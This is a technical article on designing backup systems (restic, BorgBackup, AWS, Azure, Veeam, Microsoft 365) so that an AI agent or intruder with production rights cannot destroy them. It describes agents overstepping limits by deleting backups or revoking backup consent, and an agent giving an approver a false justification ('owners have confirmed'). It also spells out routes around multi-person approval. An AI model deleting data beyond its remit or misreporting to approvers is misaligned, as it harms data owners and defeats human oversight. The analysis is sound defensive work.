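The server program described in restic's *Rest Server* has a mode that accepts new backups but refuses to delete or change old ones. If an agent on a production machine runs restic's deletion command to save space, the command fails. Few other kinds of storage offer this mode, according to restic's *Removing backup snapshots*, though running the file-transfer tool rclone between restic and the storage can provide it. The production machine can still read its old backups, so an intruder there can steal years of data. A separate setting limits each user to their own repository.

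Someone still has to delete old backups eventually, which requires full access. restic recommends doing this from a separate, well-secured machine, which also needs the repository's password. The administrator who started the forum thread *Rest-server --append-only* discovered this after setting up a server for several departments, which would not share their passwords with him. A machine with both the password and delete rights can read and destroy every backup in the repository, so it belongs with the backup administrators' other systems and should not run any production agents.

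In version 1 of BorgBackup, by contrast, append-only mode lets the production machine run the delete and prune commands. BorgBackup's *Additional Notes* explains that the program only marks the data as deleted and keeps the files. An agent that deletes forty backups therefore sees them vanish from the list without an error, but an administrator can bring them back using a log of every change. In BorgBackup's example, the last change before an intruder arrives is number 5, so the administrator restores the repository to that state by removing data files 6 to 13 and some expendable index files.

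This works only until somebody compacts the repository, which frees the space that deleted data occupies. Many companies compact on a schedule from an administrator's machine, where append-only mode is off. If the agent deletes the backups on Monday and the schedule runs on Tuesday, they are gone for good. (BorgBackup also warns that any write in normal mode removes the data, but this seems to date from before version 1.2, which made compaction a separate step.)

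The BorgBackup project suggests checking the repository for damage before compacting. The check should catch a backup with missing pieces, which would otherwise look fine in the list. It probably won't catch forty missing backups, because a repository without them is still consistent. Thomas Waldmann (2018), a BorgBackup developer, suggested in *questions about append-only mode repository* either never leaving append-only mode, and paying for ever more storage, or making sure that the existing backups are all you need before deleting anything. He added that the program offers little help with the second option.

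BorgBackup's next major version replaces append-only mode with stricter permissions. Its `borg serve` command has a `no-delete` setting, which refuses deletion, and a `write-only` setting, which also stops the production machine from reading old backups.

These settings don't stop someone who can sign in to the backup server from deleting the files directly. BorgBackup's documentation therefore advises restricting the production machine's key so that it can start only the BorgBackup server program.

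### How empty backups push out good ones

An agent that can only add backups may still cause the company's own pruning rule to delete old ones. Suppose a server has sent one good backup every night for 30 nights, and an administrator's machine prunes the repository every evening. On the afternoon of day 30, an agent accidentally empties the data folder, then runs the backup job seven times while investigating why the application has failed.

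If the rule is to keep the last seven backups, that evening's pruning keeps the seven empty ones and deletes every good one. If the rule is to keep everything from the last 30 days, all 30 good backups remain. Debian's *borg-prune* manual page for BorgBackup 1 describes `--keep-last` as keeping the last N backups and `--keep-within` as keeping all backups from a given period, however many there are. restic has options with the same names.

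The 30-day rule also has limits, and restic and BorgBackup apply it differently when backups stop. restic counts the 30 days back from the newest backup, whereas BorgBackup counts back from the current time. The table shows how many good backups remain in each case.

| Rule | Seven empty backups in one afternoon | An empty backup every night for 31 nights | No backups at all for 45 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
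| Keep the last 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Keep one a day for the last 7 days with backups | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Keep 30 days, restic | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Keep 30 days, BorgBackup | 30 | 0 | 0 |

A BorgBackup user who relies on the 30-day rule alone therefore loses every backup if an agent turns off the backup job, the pruning job keeps running, and nobody notices for a month. Adding a rule to keep the last seven backups fixes this. According to Debian's manual page, backups kept by the 30-day rule don't count toward the seven, so seven older ones would stay as well. BorgBackup's *borg prune*, which covers the next major version, gives the two rules as `--keep 30d` and `--keep 7`, so mistakenly adding a "d" to the second would turn the safer rule into the weaker one.

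An attacker has more options than a confused agent, because restic lets the client choose a backup's date. In restic's own example, the rule keeps three weekly backups. The attacker sends an empty backup for each of the last three weeks, dated slightly later than the real one, and the next pruning deletes all three real backups. But restic's 30-day rule ignores future dates, so an attacker can't get around it by dating a backup ten years ahead to make every real one look old.

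restic now recommends rules based on a period for append-only repositories. Its earlier advice, which a user quotes in *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?*, was never to prune them automatically. Another user, in *Security suggestion for append-only servers*, proposed that the server reject any backup dated more than an hour in the past. This would stop the weekly trick, but it would do nothing about empty backups that arrive on time, night after night. An alarm when a backup is much smaller than the one before would catch those within a day.

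Cloud backup services mostly avoid the problem because each recovery point has its own expiry date, so adding seven empty copies to an AWS vault doesn't make the good ones expire any sooner.

### Pull and the credentials it collects

A backup system that pulls from forty servers every night needs access to all of them. BorgBackup's simplest pull method mounts each server's whole file system on the backup server, which requires root access. BorgBackup's documentation warns that the backup server could then do "unlimited damage" to the machine it backs up. With this method, an agent running on the backup server, perhaps to investigate failed jobs, effectively has administrator access to all forty servers. Veeam's catalog server creates the same risk because it stores passwords.

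Read-only access limits the damage an intruder can do from the backup server. In another of BorgBackup's methods, the server signs in to an account that can read only the files the company wants to back up. A database can have an account that exports data but changes nothing. An intruder on the backup server can still read production's data, which they could also get from the copies if these aren't encrypted. The more serious problem is that the files may include passwords and tokens. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file, and a program that can read every file on forty servers will come across many more. The company should keep such secrets out of the folders the backup account can read.

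Pull backups also protect the backup server less completely than Lord claimed. In the method that mounts the whole file system, the backup server runs programs from the production machine, so a tampered program could attack the backup server. In the method with the limited account, the backup server lets the production machine use a key during the job, and an administrator of that machine can use the key too. BorgBackup therefore restricts the key to adding backups to one repository.

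An agent that administers production can still interfere with a pull backup. It can disable the backup account as unused, close the network port, or empty the folder so that the backup server copies nothing. But the backup server controls when each copy runs and what date is recorded, so the agent can't send seven backups in an afternoon or change their dates. If backups run daily and the server keeps the last seven, the folder would have to stay empty for a week before all the good copies were replaced.

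### Restoring needs other rights

Restoring means writing to production, so a read-only credential isn't enough. BorgBackup uses the term "push restore" for the counterpart of a pull backup, in which the backup server writes the files back. If the company gives the backup system permanent write access for restores, the read-only limit no longer protects production.

The company can keep a second account for restores and leave it disabled until it is needed. However, a production administrator has to enable it, which may be impossible after an agent has broken production's sign-in. Restoring onto new machines avoids this problem because the backup team can create them with fresh credentials and needs no rights on the damaged ones. It also preserves the damaged machines for investigators.

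Restores are easier with push because a restic client can read its own backups. A client with BorgBackup's `write-only` permission cannot read them, so staff need another credential to restore, which they should not store on the same machine.

### Cross-account copies in AWS Backup

Copying between accounts in AWS Backup works like push, because the source account starts the job. AWS Backup then uses a role in the destination account to make the copy.

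AWS requires permission for a cross-account copy in several places. The management account has to turn the feature on for the organization. The role in the source account needs `backup:CopyFromBackupVault` to read the recovery point and `backup:CopyIntoBackupVault` to write to the other account. The destination vault's access policy, which lists who may do what with the vault, also has to allow `backup:CopyIntoBackupVault`. AWS's *Vault access policies* adds that AWS Backup rejects every other request from outside the account, whatever the policy contains. Even an overly broad policy therefore can't let a production administrator delete copies in that vault.

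However, a carelessly written policy can let too many accounts add copies to the vault. AWS's sample policies grant access to a single role, an account, part of an organization or all of it. If the whole organization has access, an agent in a forgotten test account can fill the vault. It is safer to grant access only to the role that runs production's backups.

Besides the backup plan, production controls two other things on which the copies depend:

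- If production encrypts its data with a customer-managed key, it has to share that key with the backup account. An agent that tidies the key's permissions may remove the unfamiliar outside account, and copying then fails. Earlier copies don't need this key.
- Once the feature is on, any member account can make itself a destination. An agent that controls both production and a test account could send the nightly copies to the test account, where it can delete them.

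AWS suggests service control policies that limit where backups can be copied. One version allows copies only to vaults with a certain tag, but an agent in the test account could add that tag to a vault there. Another lists the allowed accounts and vault names, which is harder to get around. AWS's sample of this second version appears to cover only disk snapshots, so a company that also copies databases has to extend it to cover them.

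AWS Backup can't restore directly from one account into another. Staff first have to copy the recovery point back to production, using a job started from the backup account. The production vault has to accept the copy, but the backup account never needs to sign in to production. In this respect, AWS's design is safer than most pull backups.

### A staging store between the two sides

A company can combine push and pull so that neither production nor the backup system holds a credential for the other. Production pushes its backups to a staging store, and the backup system pulls them from there into a final store. Production has no access to the final store, and the backup system can read the staging store but has no access to production.

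Suppose production pushes a backup to a staging store at midnight, and the backup system pulls it into a final store at 03:00. The staging store keeps copies for three days and the final store for 35. At noon, an agent deletes production's data and everything in the staging store. The final store still has that night's copy, so the company loses twelve hours of work. If the agent had acted at 01:00, before the pull, the newest surviving copy would have been 25 hours old.

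The pull must only add files. Many copying tools have an option that deletes files from the destination when they are missing from the source. With that option on, the 03:00 job after the agent's cleanup would empty the final store too. Saving each night's copy under a new name also stops an empty file from replacing a good one. The backup system can also compare file sizes before accepting a copy and raise an alarm when a database shrinks overnight from 500 gigabytes to two.

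The design is harder to build with AWS Backup because the account that holds a recovery point has to start the copy. The final account therefore can't pull from the staging account. The backup team has to run the staging account and start the second copy there, probably with a script. Because the staging vault re-encrypts the first copy, the second copy doesn't need production's key.

With staging, the company pays for more storage, and each copy reaches the final store a few hours later. If the final store has a strict lock, the lock already stops an agent that pushes directly from deleting anything, so staging adds little. Staging is more useful when the final store can't lock files, or when production machines belong to a subsidiary or contractor whose credentials the company would rather not accept in its main backup account.

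### The designs against a production administrator

The table shows what an agent with full rights in production, and no other credentials, can do under each design. The full-rights and add-only rows assume that nobody has locked the store.

| Design | Delete old copies | Overwrite old copies | Stop new copies | Flood the store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push with full rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
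| Push with permission only to add | No | Only if the store allows replacement | Yes | Yes |
| Push to restic's append-only server | Only through a weak pruning rule | No | Yes | Up to the size limit |
| Push to BorgBackup 1 in append-only mode | Yes, for good after compaction | Damage becomes permanent after compaction | Yes | Up to the quota |
| Pull | No | No | Yes | Yes, by creating large files |
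| AWS cross-account copy | No | No | Yes | Yes, with extra copies |
| Staging store | Only in staging | Only in staging | Yes | Yes, through staging |

An agent in production can stop new copies under any design, because the data comes from production. Pull makes this easier to notice, because a backup server that starts the job records a failure when it can't connect. A server that waits for a push may record nothing when none arrives, so a company that uses push has to give the backup server a schedule of expected copies.

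Both programs can limit flooding. restic's server has a maximum repository size, and BorgBackup has a storage quota, which is off by default. If each machine has its own repository, a limit stops one machine from using up the space that the others need. However, the flooded machine's backups fail once its repository reaches the limit, and an administrator may then run the usual pruning command to make room. If the pruning rule keeps the last seven backups, the command would delete the good ones and keep the newest unwanted ones. Deleting the unwanted backups one by one is safer, and restic allows this by ID.

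## Requiring several people to approve deletion or shorter retention

Someone must be able to delete backups, whether to prune an append-only repository or to correct a mistake in a vault that the company hasn't permanently locked. An agent running in that person's session can delete them too. Multi-person authorization limits what one session can do by requiring a set number of different people to approve an operation before it proceeds. Vendors also call this multi-party approval, multi-user authorization, quorum authorization or four-eyes authorization, and they differ greatly in which operations they protect.

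### Azure's Resource Guard

Azure Backup keeps the approval rule in a separate resource, the Resource Guard. Once a company links a vault to a guard, Azure checks permissions on both the vault and the guard before it carries out a protected operation.

Suppose Dana administers the vault and Omar, who works in security, owns the guard. Dana has only the Reader role on the guard, which she needs to link the vault to it. If she tries to turn off the vault's immutability, the request fails until Omar gives her the Backup MUA Operator role on the guard. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* lists the operations a guard covers.

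| Operation on the vault | Can Omar exempt it? |
| --- | --- |
| Turn off soft delete or other security features | No |
| Unlink the vault from the guard | No |
| Stop backups and delete the data | Yes |
| Stop backups and keep the data | Yes |
| Shorten retention or back up less often | Yes |
| Turn off immutability | Yes |
| Get the security PIN for MARS, Microsoft's backup program for single machines | Yes |

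The guard covers all of these by default, and any exemption applies to every vault linked to the guard. It does not cover destroying an encryption key, canceling the subscription or removing other people's roles. It also does not affect what an agent does directly to the original resource, so an agent can delete a production machine without anyone's approval, although the copies in the vault remain.

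Microsoft recommends granting the role through Privileged Identity Management. Omar marks Dana as eligible, she requests the role when she needs it, an approver accepts, and the role lapses at the end of the approved period. This works only if Omar has switched on the approval step. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* warns that every request is approved automatically if no approver is configured. An agent in Dana's session could then request the role and use it within a minute. Microsoft advises testing that the guard blocks protected operations. The test should also include a role request, to check that it waits for a person to approve it.

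The approval also covers a role for a period of time rather than a single operation. If Omar gives Dana four hours to shorten the retention of one backup policy, an agent in her session can use the same four hours to stop backups and delete the data. The Operator role also lets the agent unlink the vault from the guard, and the vault then stays unprotected after the role expires. Omar should therefore approve short periods and set an alarm for unlinking. He also must not grant Contributor or Backup MUA Admin, because either role would let Dana delete the guard itself.

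### Where the guard has to be

A company can put the guard in the vault's own subscription, in another subscription of the same tenant, or in another tenant. Microsoft rates the isolation of these options as least, medium and maximum, respectively.

If the guard and the vault share a subscription, a role on the subscription applies to both. Microsoft warns that Contributor rights on the guard override the protection, so an agent with the Contributor role on the subscription needs no approval. This placement protects only against people whose rights are limited to the vault.

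Moving the guard to another subscription keeps that agent out, but not a Global Administrator, who can elevate their access and then assign roles in any subscription of the tenant. An agent with a Global Administrator's credentials would need four requests:

1. Elevate its access.
2. Give itself Backup MUA Operator on the guard.
3. Give itself Backup Contributor on the vault.
4. Delete the backups, or turn off whatever setting protects them.

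Privileged Identity Management doesn't prevent the second step because it controls requests for a role, and this agent assigns the role directly. The same steps work when the guard is in the vault's subscription.

Elevated access applies only within its own tenant, so the second step fails if the guard is in another tenant. Microsoft says that an attacker with credentials stolen from the first tenant can't perform protected operations unless a security administrator in the second approves. This is true as long as nobody in the first tenant can sign in as that security administrator.

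*Protecting Azure Backups with Resource Guard*, a post on the independent blog Journey of the Geek, describes a lab test in which a user with the Contributor role on the vault's subscription could initially change the soft-delete setting. After the blogger linked the vault to a guard in a second tenant, Azure stopped the user from editing a backup policy. However, the guard's owner was a guest in the second tenant, and both users' accounts came from the same Active Directory. An administrator of that directory could have reset the owner's password, signed in and granted the role needed to edit the policy. The guard stopped a vault administrator, as intended, but a company could easily overlook that this setup doesn't protect against a directory administrator.

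Microsoft's instructions also make Dana a guest in the guard's tenant. This does less harm because someone who takes over her account can only request the role, which Omar still has to approve. Omar's account must exist only in the second tenant.

### What AWS multi-party approval covers

In AWS multi-party approval, a requester asks for an operation, an administrator sets up the approval team, and approvers vote. A team must have 3 to 20 approvers and a threshold of at least two approvals. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains that each request opens a 24-hour session, and that an approver who doesn't answer counts as having rejected the request. Once every invited approver has accepted the invitation, changes to the team's members or threshold need the team's approval.

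When enough approvers agree, AWS runs the operation automatically with the requester's permissions. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, AWS checks those permissions before it opens the session and again before it runs the operation. A company that becomes suspicious between the two checks can therefore stop the operation by removing the requester's permissions. Approvers get no email about the result.

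For backups, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists four protected operations, all on logically air-gapped vaults:

- opening the vault to a recovery account, by creating a restore access vault there
- taking that access away again
- attaching an approval team to the vault
- detaching the team

AWS's approval feature doesn't cover deletion or shorter retention. The vault's compliance lock already blocks both, and no vote can override it. Once a copy's retention has ended, an administrator of the account that owns the vault can delete the copy without a vote. AWS doesn't offer second-person approval of deletions for ordinary vaults either, and a single administrator can remove a governance lock from one.

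AWS has also described the feature as a control on restores. Before an October 2026 update, its recovery architecture post said that the feature requires approvers "before a restore proceeds". But the same post says that restores can start from the owning account or any account the customer has shared the vault with. An earlier AWS post describes ordinary sharing as the everyday route and approval as the route for when the owning account or the whole organization is inaccessible. The list of protected operations doesn't include restore jobs. The claim is therefore true of a recovery account with no other access to the vault, but an administrator of the owning account can restore without approval.

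The feature mainly protects against losing access to the account that owns the vault. If an agent locks everyone out of that account, a recovery account can still request access to the vault, and the agent can't revoke that access without the team's approval.

The protection begins only when the company attaches an approval team. AWS's *Requester tasks* states that attaching the first team needs no approval, while replacing it needs the current team's consent. If the company delays, an agent that controls the account could attach a team of its own choosing, and the company couldn't replace it without that team's consent. AWS suggests a service control policy that limits which teams anyone can attach. The sample policy denies `backup:AssociateMultiPartyApprovalTeam`, but AWS's list of operations has `AssociateBackupVaultMpaApprovalTeam`, so the sample may block nothing. A company should test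 it before relying on it.

The approvers should sign in through the second organization that AWS recommends for recovery. AWS also advises using a different vendor's identity provider for that organization, and it needs to include only the approvers. The company has to share the approval team with its recovery accounts in advance, because during an incident it may have lost the account that owns the team. It also needs an offline record of the vault's identifier, which is required on the request form.

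### The emailed code

When all members of an approval team sign in through one Identity Center, its administrator could impersonate them by resetting their credentials or changing where they sign in. AWS (2026) addressed this risk on February 2, when it began requiring approvers to enter a one-time code with each vote. AWS emails the six-digit code to the approver's registered address, and the approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it.

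In a second notice on May 27, AWS (2026) announced the same requirement for votes on logically air-gapped vaults. It applies to new and existing sessions, costs nothing and needs no setup. The February notice already covered voting wherever AWS offers the feature, so the May notice may only confirm the change for backup customers.

The emailed code makes impersonating an approver harder, but it also means the approver's mailbox has to be protected. An Identity Center administrator who also administers the company's email can reset an approver's password and read the code. Neither notice covers what happens if the administrator changes the registered address before the vote. If the approvers' mail runs in production's Microsoft 365 tenant, a Global Administrator there can get the codes even when the approvers' sign-in is in a separate organization.

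### Approval in backup products

Veeam's software requires a second user to approve certain operations if the company turns on four-eyes authorization. Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization* says that the approver needs the Backup Administrator or Security Administrator role, and that the company must have at least two such users before it turns the feature on. The company sets how long a request stays open, between 1 and 30 days. Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization Request Expired* says that the software automatically rejects unanswered requests for operations such as deleting a backup or a snapshot, deleting a copy of Veeam's own configuration, and turning off four-eyes authorization itself.

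An older edition of Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization* notes that even an approved request can't delete an immutable file. Veeam's *Backup Repositories* says that, as of version 13.1, a second user must also approve any reduction of the immutability period on hardened repositories.

Four-eyes authorization only covers actions taken through Veeam's software, so it wouldn't have stopped the agent that deleted the files on BK01 directly. It also depends on the two users being different people. If the administrator role is assigned to a group in the production directory, anyone who can edit the group can add a second account and use it to approve their own request.

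Cohesity's *NetBackup operations that need multi-person authorization* gives a longer list of operations for which NetBackup, a backup product for large companies, can require approval: expiring backups early, changing their expiry date, removing a retention lock, editing backup policies and changing encryption keys. A company can also exempt users. Adding an exempted user needs approval, but if the company has already exempted the account that runs its nightly scripts, an agent using that account probably needs no approval for any of these operations.

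The table compares which powers need approval, going by the operations that each vendor names.

| Feature | Delete copies | Shorten retention | Stop new backups | Change keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure Resource Guard | Yes, unless exempted | Yes, unless exempted | Yes, unless exempted | Not named |
| AWS multi-party approval | No, the vault lock refuses it | No, the vault lock refuses it | No | No |
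| Veeam four-eyes authorization | Yes | For the immutability period, from version 13.1 | Not named | Not named |
| NetBackup multi-person authorization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rubrik, another backup vendor, calls its version Quorum Authorization. On Google Cloud, a company can use Privileged Access Manager, which grants a role for a limited time after someone approves the request. It has the same weakness as Microsoft's service, because the approval covers everything the role permits, and a project Owner can grant the role directly without a request.

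Vendor support can be another way around the approvers. *Veeam MFA and Four Eyes*, a post on a personal blog, warns that a wrong setting can lock administrators out of the Veeam server, and advises having a support contract before turning the feature on. If a vendor's staff can let a locked-out customer back in, an intruder who convinces them may get the same help. A buyer should ask whether support can switch off the approval rule or remove a lock, and how many named people at the customer must confirm it first. This isn't a concern with a strict AWS lock, which even AWS can't remove.

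### What a threshold is worth

If a single approver wrongly approves a harmful request with probability 0.1, requiring approval from two of three such people reduces the probability to 0.028, assuming their errors are independent. The request passes when exactly two of them are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or when all three are (0.1³ = 0.001).

A higher threshold also makes it harder to get a legitimate request approved. The last column assumes each approver has a 0.2 probability of being unreachable for the whole session.

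| Approvals needed | Harmful request passes | Too few people to approve anything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.010 | 0.360 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.104 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.058 |

Three of five is better than two of three on both counts but requires two more suitable people. Adding people without raising the threshold makes wrong approvals more likely. AWS allows a team of 20 with a threshold of two, and if all 20 vote, the probability that at least two are wrong is about 0.61. According to the AWS guide, a session ends when a threshold of members "approves or denies" the request, which may mean that two denials also end it. If so, the first three votes would decide every request, and the probability of a wrong approval would stay at 0.028 however large the team.

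These calculations assume that the approvers are independent. If an agent controls one account in a two-of-three team, it needs one wrong approval from the other two people, which has a probability of 0.19. If it controls two accounts, it needs no one else's approval. Even requiring all three approvals doesn't stop an administrator who can sign in as all three approvers.

Shared mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose one harmful request in twenty comes with a story so convincing that every approver accepts it, and the approvers judge the rest independently. The probability that at least two of three approve a harmful request rises from 0.028 to about 0.077. Most of that is the shared 0.05, which a bigger team doesn't reduce. Choosing approvers from different departments helps more than enlarging the team, if they know different things about the systems involved.

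### When the requester is an agent

On AWS, approvers see who made the request, from which account and region, when, and for what operation. They also see the requester's comment, which is usually the only explanation for the request. The comment is optional, and an agent can write a convincing one.

An agent can mislead an approver without intending to. Suppose Dana asks an agent to cut storage costs, and it requests the guard role with the explanation "Removing backups of 40 retired servers, owners have confirmed." The agent found 40 servers that had sent no backups for a month. It didn't ask any owners, but a language model can easily produce that phrase because it is common in such requests. Six of the servers are only switched off until the annual accounts. Omar, the approver, sees a tidy request from a colleague he trusts.

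Microsoft's service can require a ticket number with each request, but this does little if the agent can open tickets. AWS advises approvers to check a request through a separate channel before approving it. That works against an intruder who has stolen Dana's session, because Dana will say on the phone that she asked for nothing. In the example, though, she would say that she did ask for a cleanup, so Omar has to find out which copies would be deleted and call someone who would need them.

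Veeam's requests make this easier because they include the object, as in "Delete backup VM01". A request for a role on an Azure guard shows only the role and the period, so Omar could also ask for the list of backups and compare it with the log afterward.

Approvers also use agents. An assistant that sorts an approver's mail and works in their browser has access to the notification, the signed-in approval portal and the emailed code, and ten minutes is enough time for it to approve a request. If two of three approvers have told such assistants to handle routine requests, both votes come from a language model reading the same comment. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. An emailed code meets that standard only if no agent can read the mailbox, so approvers need an account and a mailbox that they use only for approvals, preferably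 on a separate device.

### Approval fatigue

People who get many requests start approving them without reading. In the best-known case, in September 2022, an intruder with an Uber contractor's password kept triggering sign-in requests on the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. That case involved only one person approving a sign-in, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often backup approvers make the same mistake. The 0.1 used above is an assumption, and a tired team could do much worse.

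Repeated requests would raise the risk even if approvers never got tired. If each harmful request has a 0.028 probability of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 0.25 for ten requests and 0.51 for 25. An agent that treats a rejection as a temporary error could easily submit 25. In practice the votes wouldn't be independent, because an approver may become suspicious after the third request or give in after the twentieth. A sensible rule is to block anyone from resubmitting a rejected request until the approver has spoken to the requester.

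Approvers can give each request more attention when there are fewer of them, but some ways of reducing the number weaken the protection. A company could exempt common operations from its Resource Guard, but then an agent can perform them without approval on every linked vault. A long approved period also cuts the number of requests, but it gives an agent more time to misuse the role. It seems better to save routine deletions for one short period each month and agree on the list beforehand. The emailed code also helps a little, because nobody can approve a request with a single tap.

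A company can also measure how often approvers wrongly approve requests. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test requests that show which approvers are active, and AWS recommends running one every 90 days. These tests check only whether people respond, and they could strengthen the habit of approving, since approval is presumably the right answer to a routine test. An occasional false request that approvers ought to reject would test their judgment, provided that approving it does no harm. If five people each vote on four such requests and 2 of the 20 votes are approvals, the estimated error rate is 0.1.

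### When approvers are absent

AWS treats an unanswered approval request as rejected. If the request was to delete backups, the copies stay and the company pays for some extra storage. The same rule delays recovery if nobody answers a request to open a vault after an incident, because the company can't reach its backups by that route. An Azure guard doesn't cause this delay, because restoring is not one of its protected operations.

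AWS counts an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response, or if the approver's Identity Center account is disabled or deleted. Approvers may not sign in for months, so an agent that disables unused accounts could leave a team unable to approve requests without changing the vault itself. If it disables two of the three accounts in a two-of-three team, the remaining approver can't approve a restore. That approver apparently can't approve replacements either, because an active team has to consent to its own changes, so somebody would have to enable the old accounts again. Setting up a new team also takes time. Invitations expire after 24 hours, and a single refusal leaves the team inactive.

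Requiring approval can also block ordinary work. Henke, a service provider writing on Veeam's forum, reported that after his company turned on four-eyes authorization, its customers could no longer delete their own backups through the web portal it runs for them. Veeam's portal software rejects these requests instead of sending them for approval. A company in that position may be tempted to turn the feature off, so providers should test their customer-facing tools before turning it on.

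Since 2026, AWS approvers have also needed working email to vote, because voting requires an emailed code. If an agent has broken production's mail, approvers whose registered addresses are there won't receive their codes. When notifications are late, AWS suggests sharing the portal link by other means, but approvers who reach the request that way still need the code to vote. The registered addresses therefore have to be on a mail service that production's administrators don't run, and a recovery drill should include a vote with production's mail switched off.

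## Backups of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace

Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace run on the provider's computers, so a company that uses them for mail and files has no server of its own to copy. A backup program has to request the data through the provider's API, and only an administrator of the company's tenant can allow that. Even if another vendor stores the copies, production administrators can stop new backups by withdrawing that permission.

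### How a backup service gets in

Microsoft Entra ID gives an outside program its own identity in the tenant, called an application, which can hold permissions much as a user holds roles. An administrator can accept an application's permissions for the whole company, which Microsoft calls admin consent. Microsoft warns that this consent can give the application's publisher full access to all mailboxes or sites, and advises customers to refuse it if they don't know who controls the application.

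Backup services need broad access to the tenants they protect. Veeam's cloud backup service for Microsoft 365 requires a Global Administrator account to connect a tenant automatically (*Adding Microsoft 365 Tenants*). Veeam's *Microsoft Entra Application Permissions* lists `full_access_as_app`, for reading and restoring mailboxes, and `Sites.FullControl.All`, which covers every SharePoint site (shared files) and OneDrive account (personal files). Veeam says it uses the SharePoint permission for reading, but the permission also allows changes and deletions.

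The automatic connection also creates a registration application with permission to change directory roles. The customer can delete this application once the tenant is connected and has little reason to keep it. The user account that the service signs in with is harder to limit. The service doesn't support Privileged Identity Management, so the account presumably needs permanent roles.

Consent for backups and restores has to come from an account in the tenant that holds the data, so a guest account from a separate backup tenant can't provide it. Quest's *Can Azure AD Guest Users (from other Azure domains) execute backup/restore operations?* explains that a guest account can grant consent, but backups and restores then fail.

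### Revoking consent

Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications* shows how a Cloud Application Administrator can revoke an application's permissions. A moderator answering Hania (2026) on Microsoft's forum wrote that this role can't consent to application permissions for Microsoft Graph, the main API for Microsoft 365 data, but that a Privileged Role Administrator can. The permissions Veeam lists include several for Graph. An agent with only the Cloud Application Administrator role could therefore cut off the backups and be unable to reconnect them.

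Revoking a permission takes one delete request. Microsoft warns that permissions granted through the API take effect immediately, with no review or confirmation. Revocations probably take effect the same way.

An agent could easily revoke a backup service's consent during a security review. If asked to find applications with too much access, it would put the backup service near the top of the list, because the service can read every mailbox and no employee seems to use it. The stored copies would remain, but new backups would fail, as would restores into the tenant, which use the same application.

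### Microsoft 365 Backup

Microsoft's own product, Microsoft 365 Backup, keeps the copies inside Microsoft 365, by default for a year. Its storage is append-only, so ransomware that encrypts a mailbox can't alter earlier copies. Administrators can still delete the copies. Microsoft allows this so that customers can stop using the service or comply with privacy law. Customers can recover deleted backups during a fixed 90-day grace period.

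Administrators can end or reduce the backups in several ways:

| Action | Who can do it | What happens to the copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch the service off | Administrators of the backup service, such as a Global Administrator | Deleted after 90 days |
| Stop paying for it | Anyone who can close the Azure subscription that pays | Deleted after a grace period, apparently the same 90 days |
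| Delete the backups of one mailbox or site | Administrators of the backup service | Deleted after 90 days |
| Shorten the retention | Administrators of the backup service | Older copies deleted after a grace period |
| Remove a user or site from the backup policy | Administrators of the backup service | Each copy kept for a year by default, with no new ones |

Microsoft bills Microsoft 365 Backup to an Azure subscription. If the billing account goes into an "unhealthy state", Microsoft starts the same deletion process as when someone switches the service off. An agent that closes Azure subscriptions with no running machines could therefore trigger the deletion of a company's mail backups without having any role in Microsoft 365. The customer can reverse this by fixing the billing or contacting Microsoft support.

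Until September 2025, administrators couldn't delete the backups of a single mailbox in Microsoft 365 Backup. *Introducing Protection Unit Offboarding in Microsoft 365 Backup* (diksha050, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of the feature, gives a grace period before deletion of typically 30 to 90 days. Microsoft's documentation gives 90 days, as does Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm. An agent must remove the mailbox from its backup policy before starting the deletion, but it can do both with commands.

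Microsoft (2026) announced in July that administrators could now set backup retention for each policy, from three months to two years. If an agent cuts retention from a year to three months to save money, the company loses nine months of history once the grace period ends. The announcement doesn't give the length of that period, so a company shouldn't assume it has 90 days.

Deleting a user does less damage because, according to Microsoft, the service keeps each copy of the user's mailbox for a year after making it. Restoring the mailbox is harder once the account is permanently deleted, because staff must first convert the inactive mailbox into a new one.

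Microsoft's main safeguard within the 90 days is an email alert to a list of administrators. The customer has to turn on the alerts, which arrive as a daily digest and cover the deletion of backups, paused policies, billing problems and changes to the list itself. Microsoft argues that another administrator can then undo a malicious act before it does harm. That should work for an agent's mistake. It works less well if the agent has Global Administrator rights and has also disabled the other administrators, whose mailboxes are normally in the same tenant. The customer would then have to regain control of the tenant within 90 days.

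Microsoft 365 Backup keeps its copies inside Microsoft 365, which makes large restores faster. Microsoft claims speeds of 1 to 3 terabytes an hour and says that copying large amounts of data back from a remote store can take weeks or months. Microsoft has an interest in these claims because it sells the product, but the difference would matter to a company that has lost thousands of mailboxes. The company could use Microsoft 365 Backup for quick restores and keep a second copy elsewhere in case it loses the tenant.

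### Outside services and their sign-in

An outside backup service with its own storage can refuse requests that Microsoft's service would accept. In Veeam's service, customers can lengthen the retention period but not shorten it, according to Veeam's *Data Backup*. They can't delete data once it is backed up, and deleting a backup policy leaves the data it covered in place. They have to contact Veeam's support to remove a whole tenant, according to Veeam's *Viewing Microsoft 365 Tenants*. The drawback is that a company that has to erase one person's mail early would presumably need Veeam's help.

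If the subscription expires, Veeam keeps the copies for a period set in its service agreement, apparently about 30 days, and then deletes them. That is shorter than Microsoft's 90 days, so a company needs to know who can cancel the contract and who would receive the warning.

Backups bought from an outside vendor may still be stored inside Microsoft 365. One of Veeam's plans, Express, uses Microsoft's backup storage. Veeam's *Offboarding Protection Units* describes how customers on that plan can delete a user's backups, which are permanently gone on day 91. Buyers should therefore ask where each plan keeps its copies.

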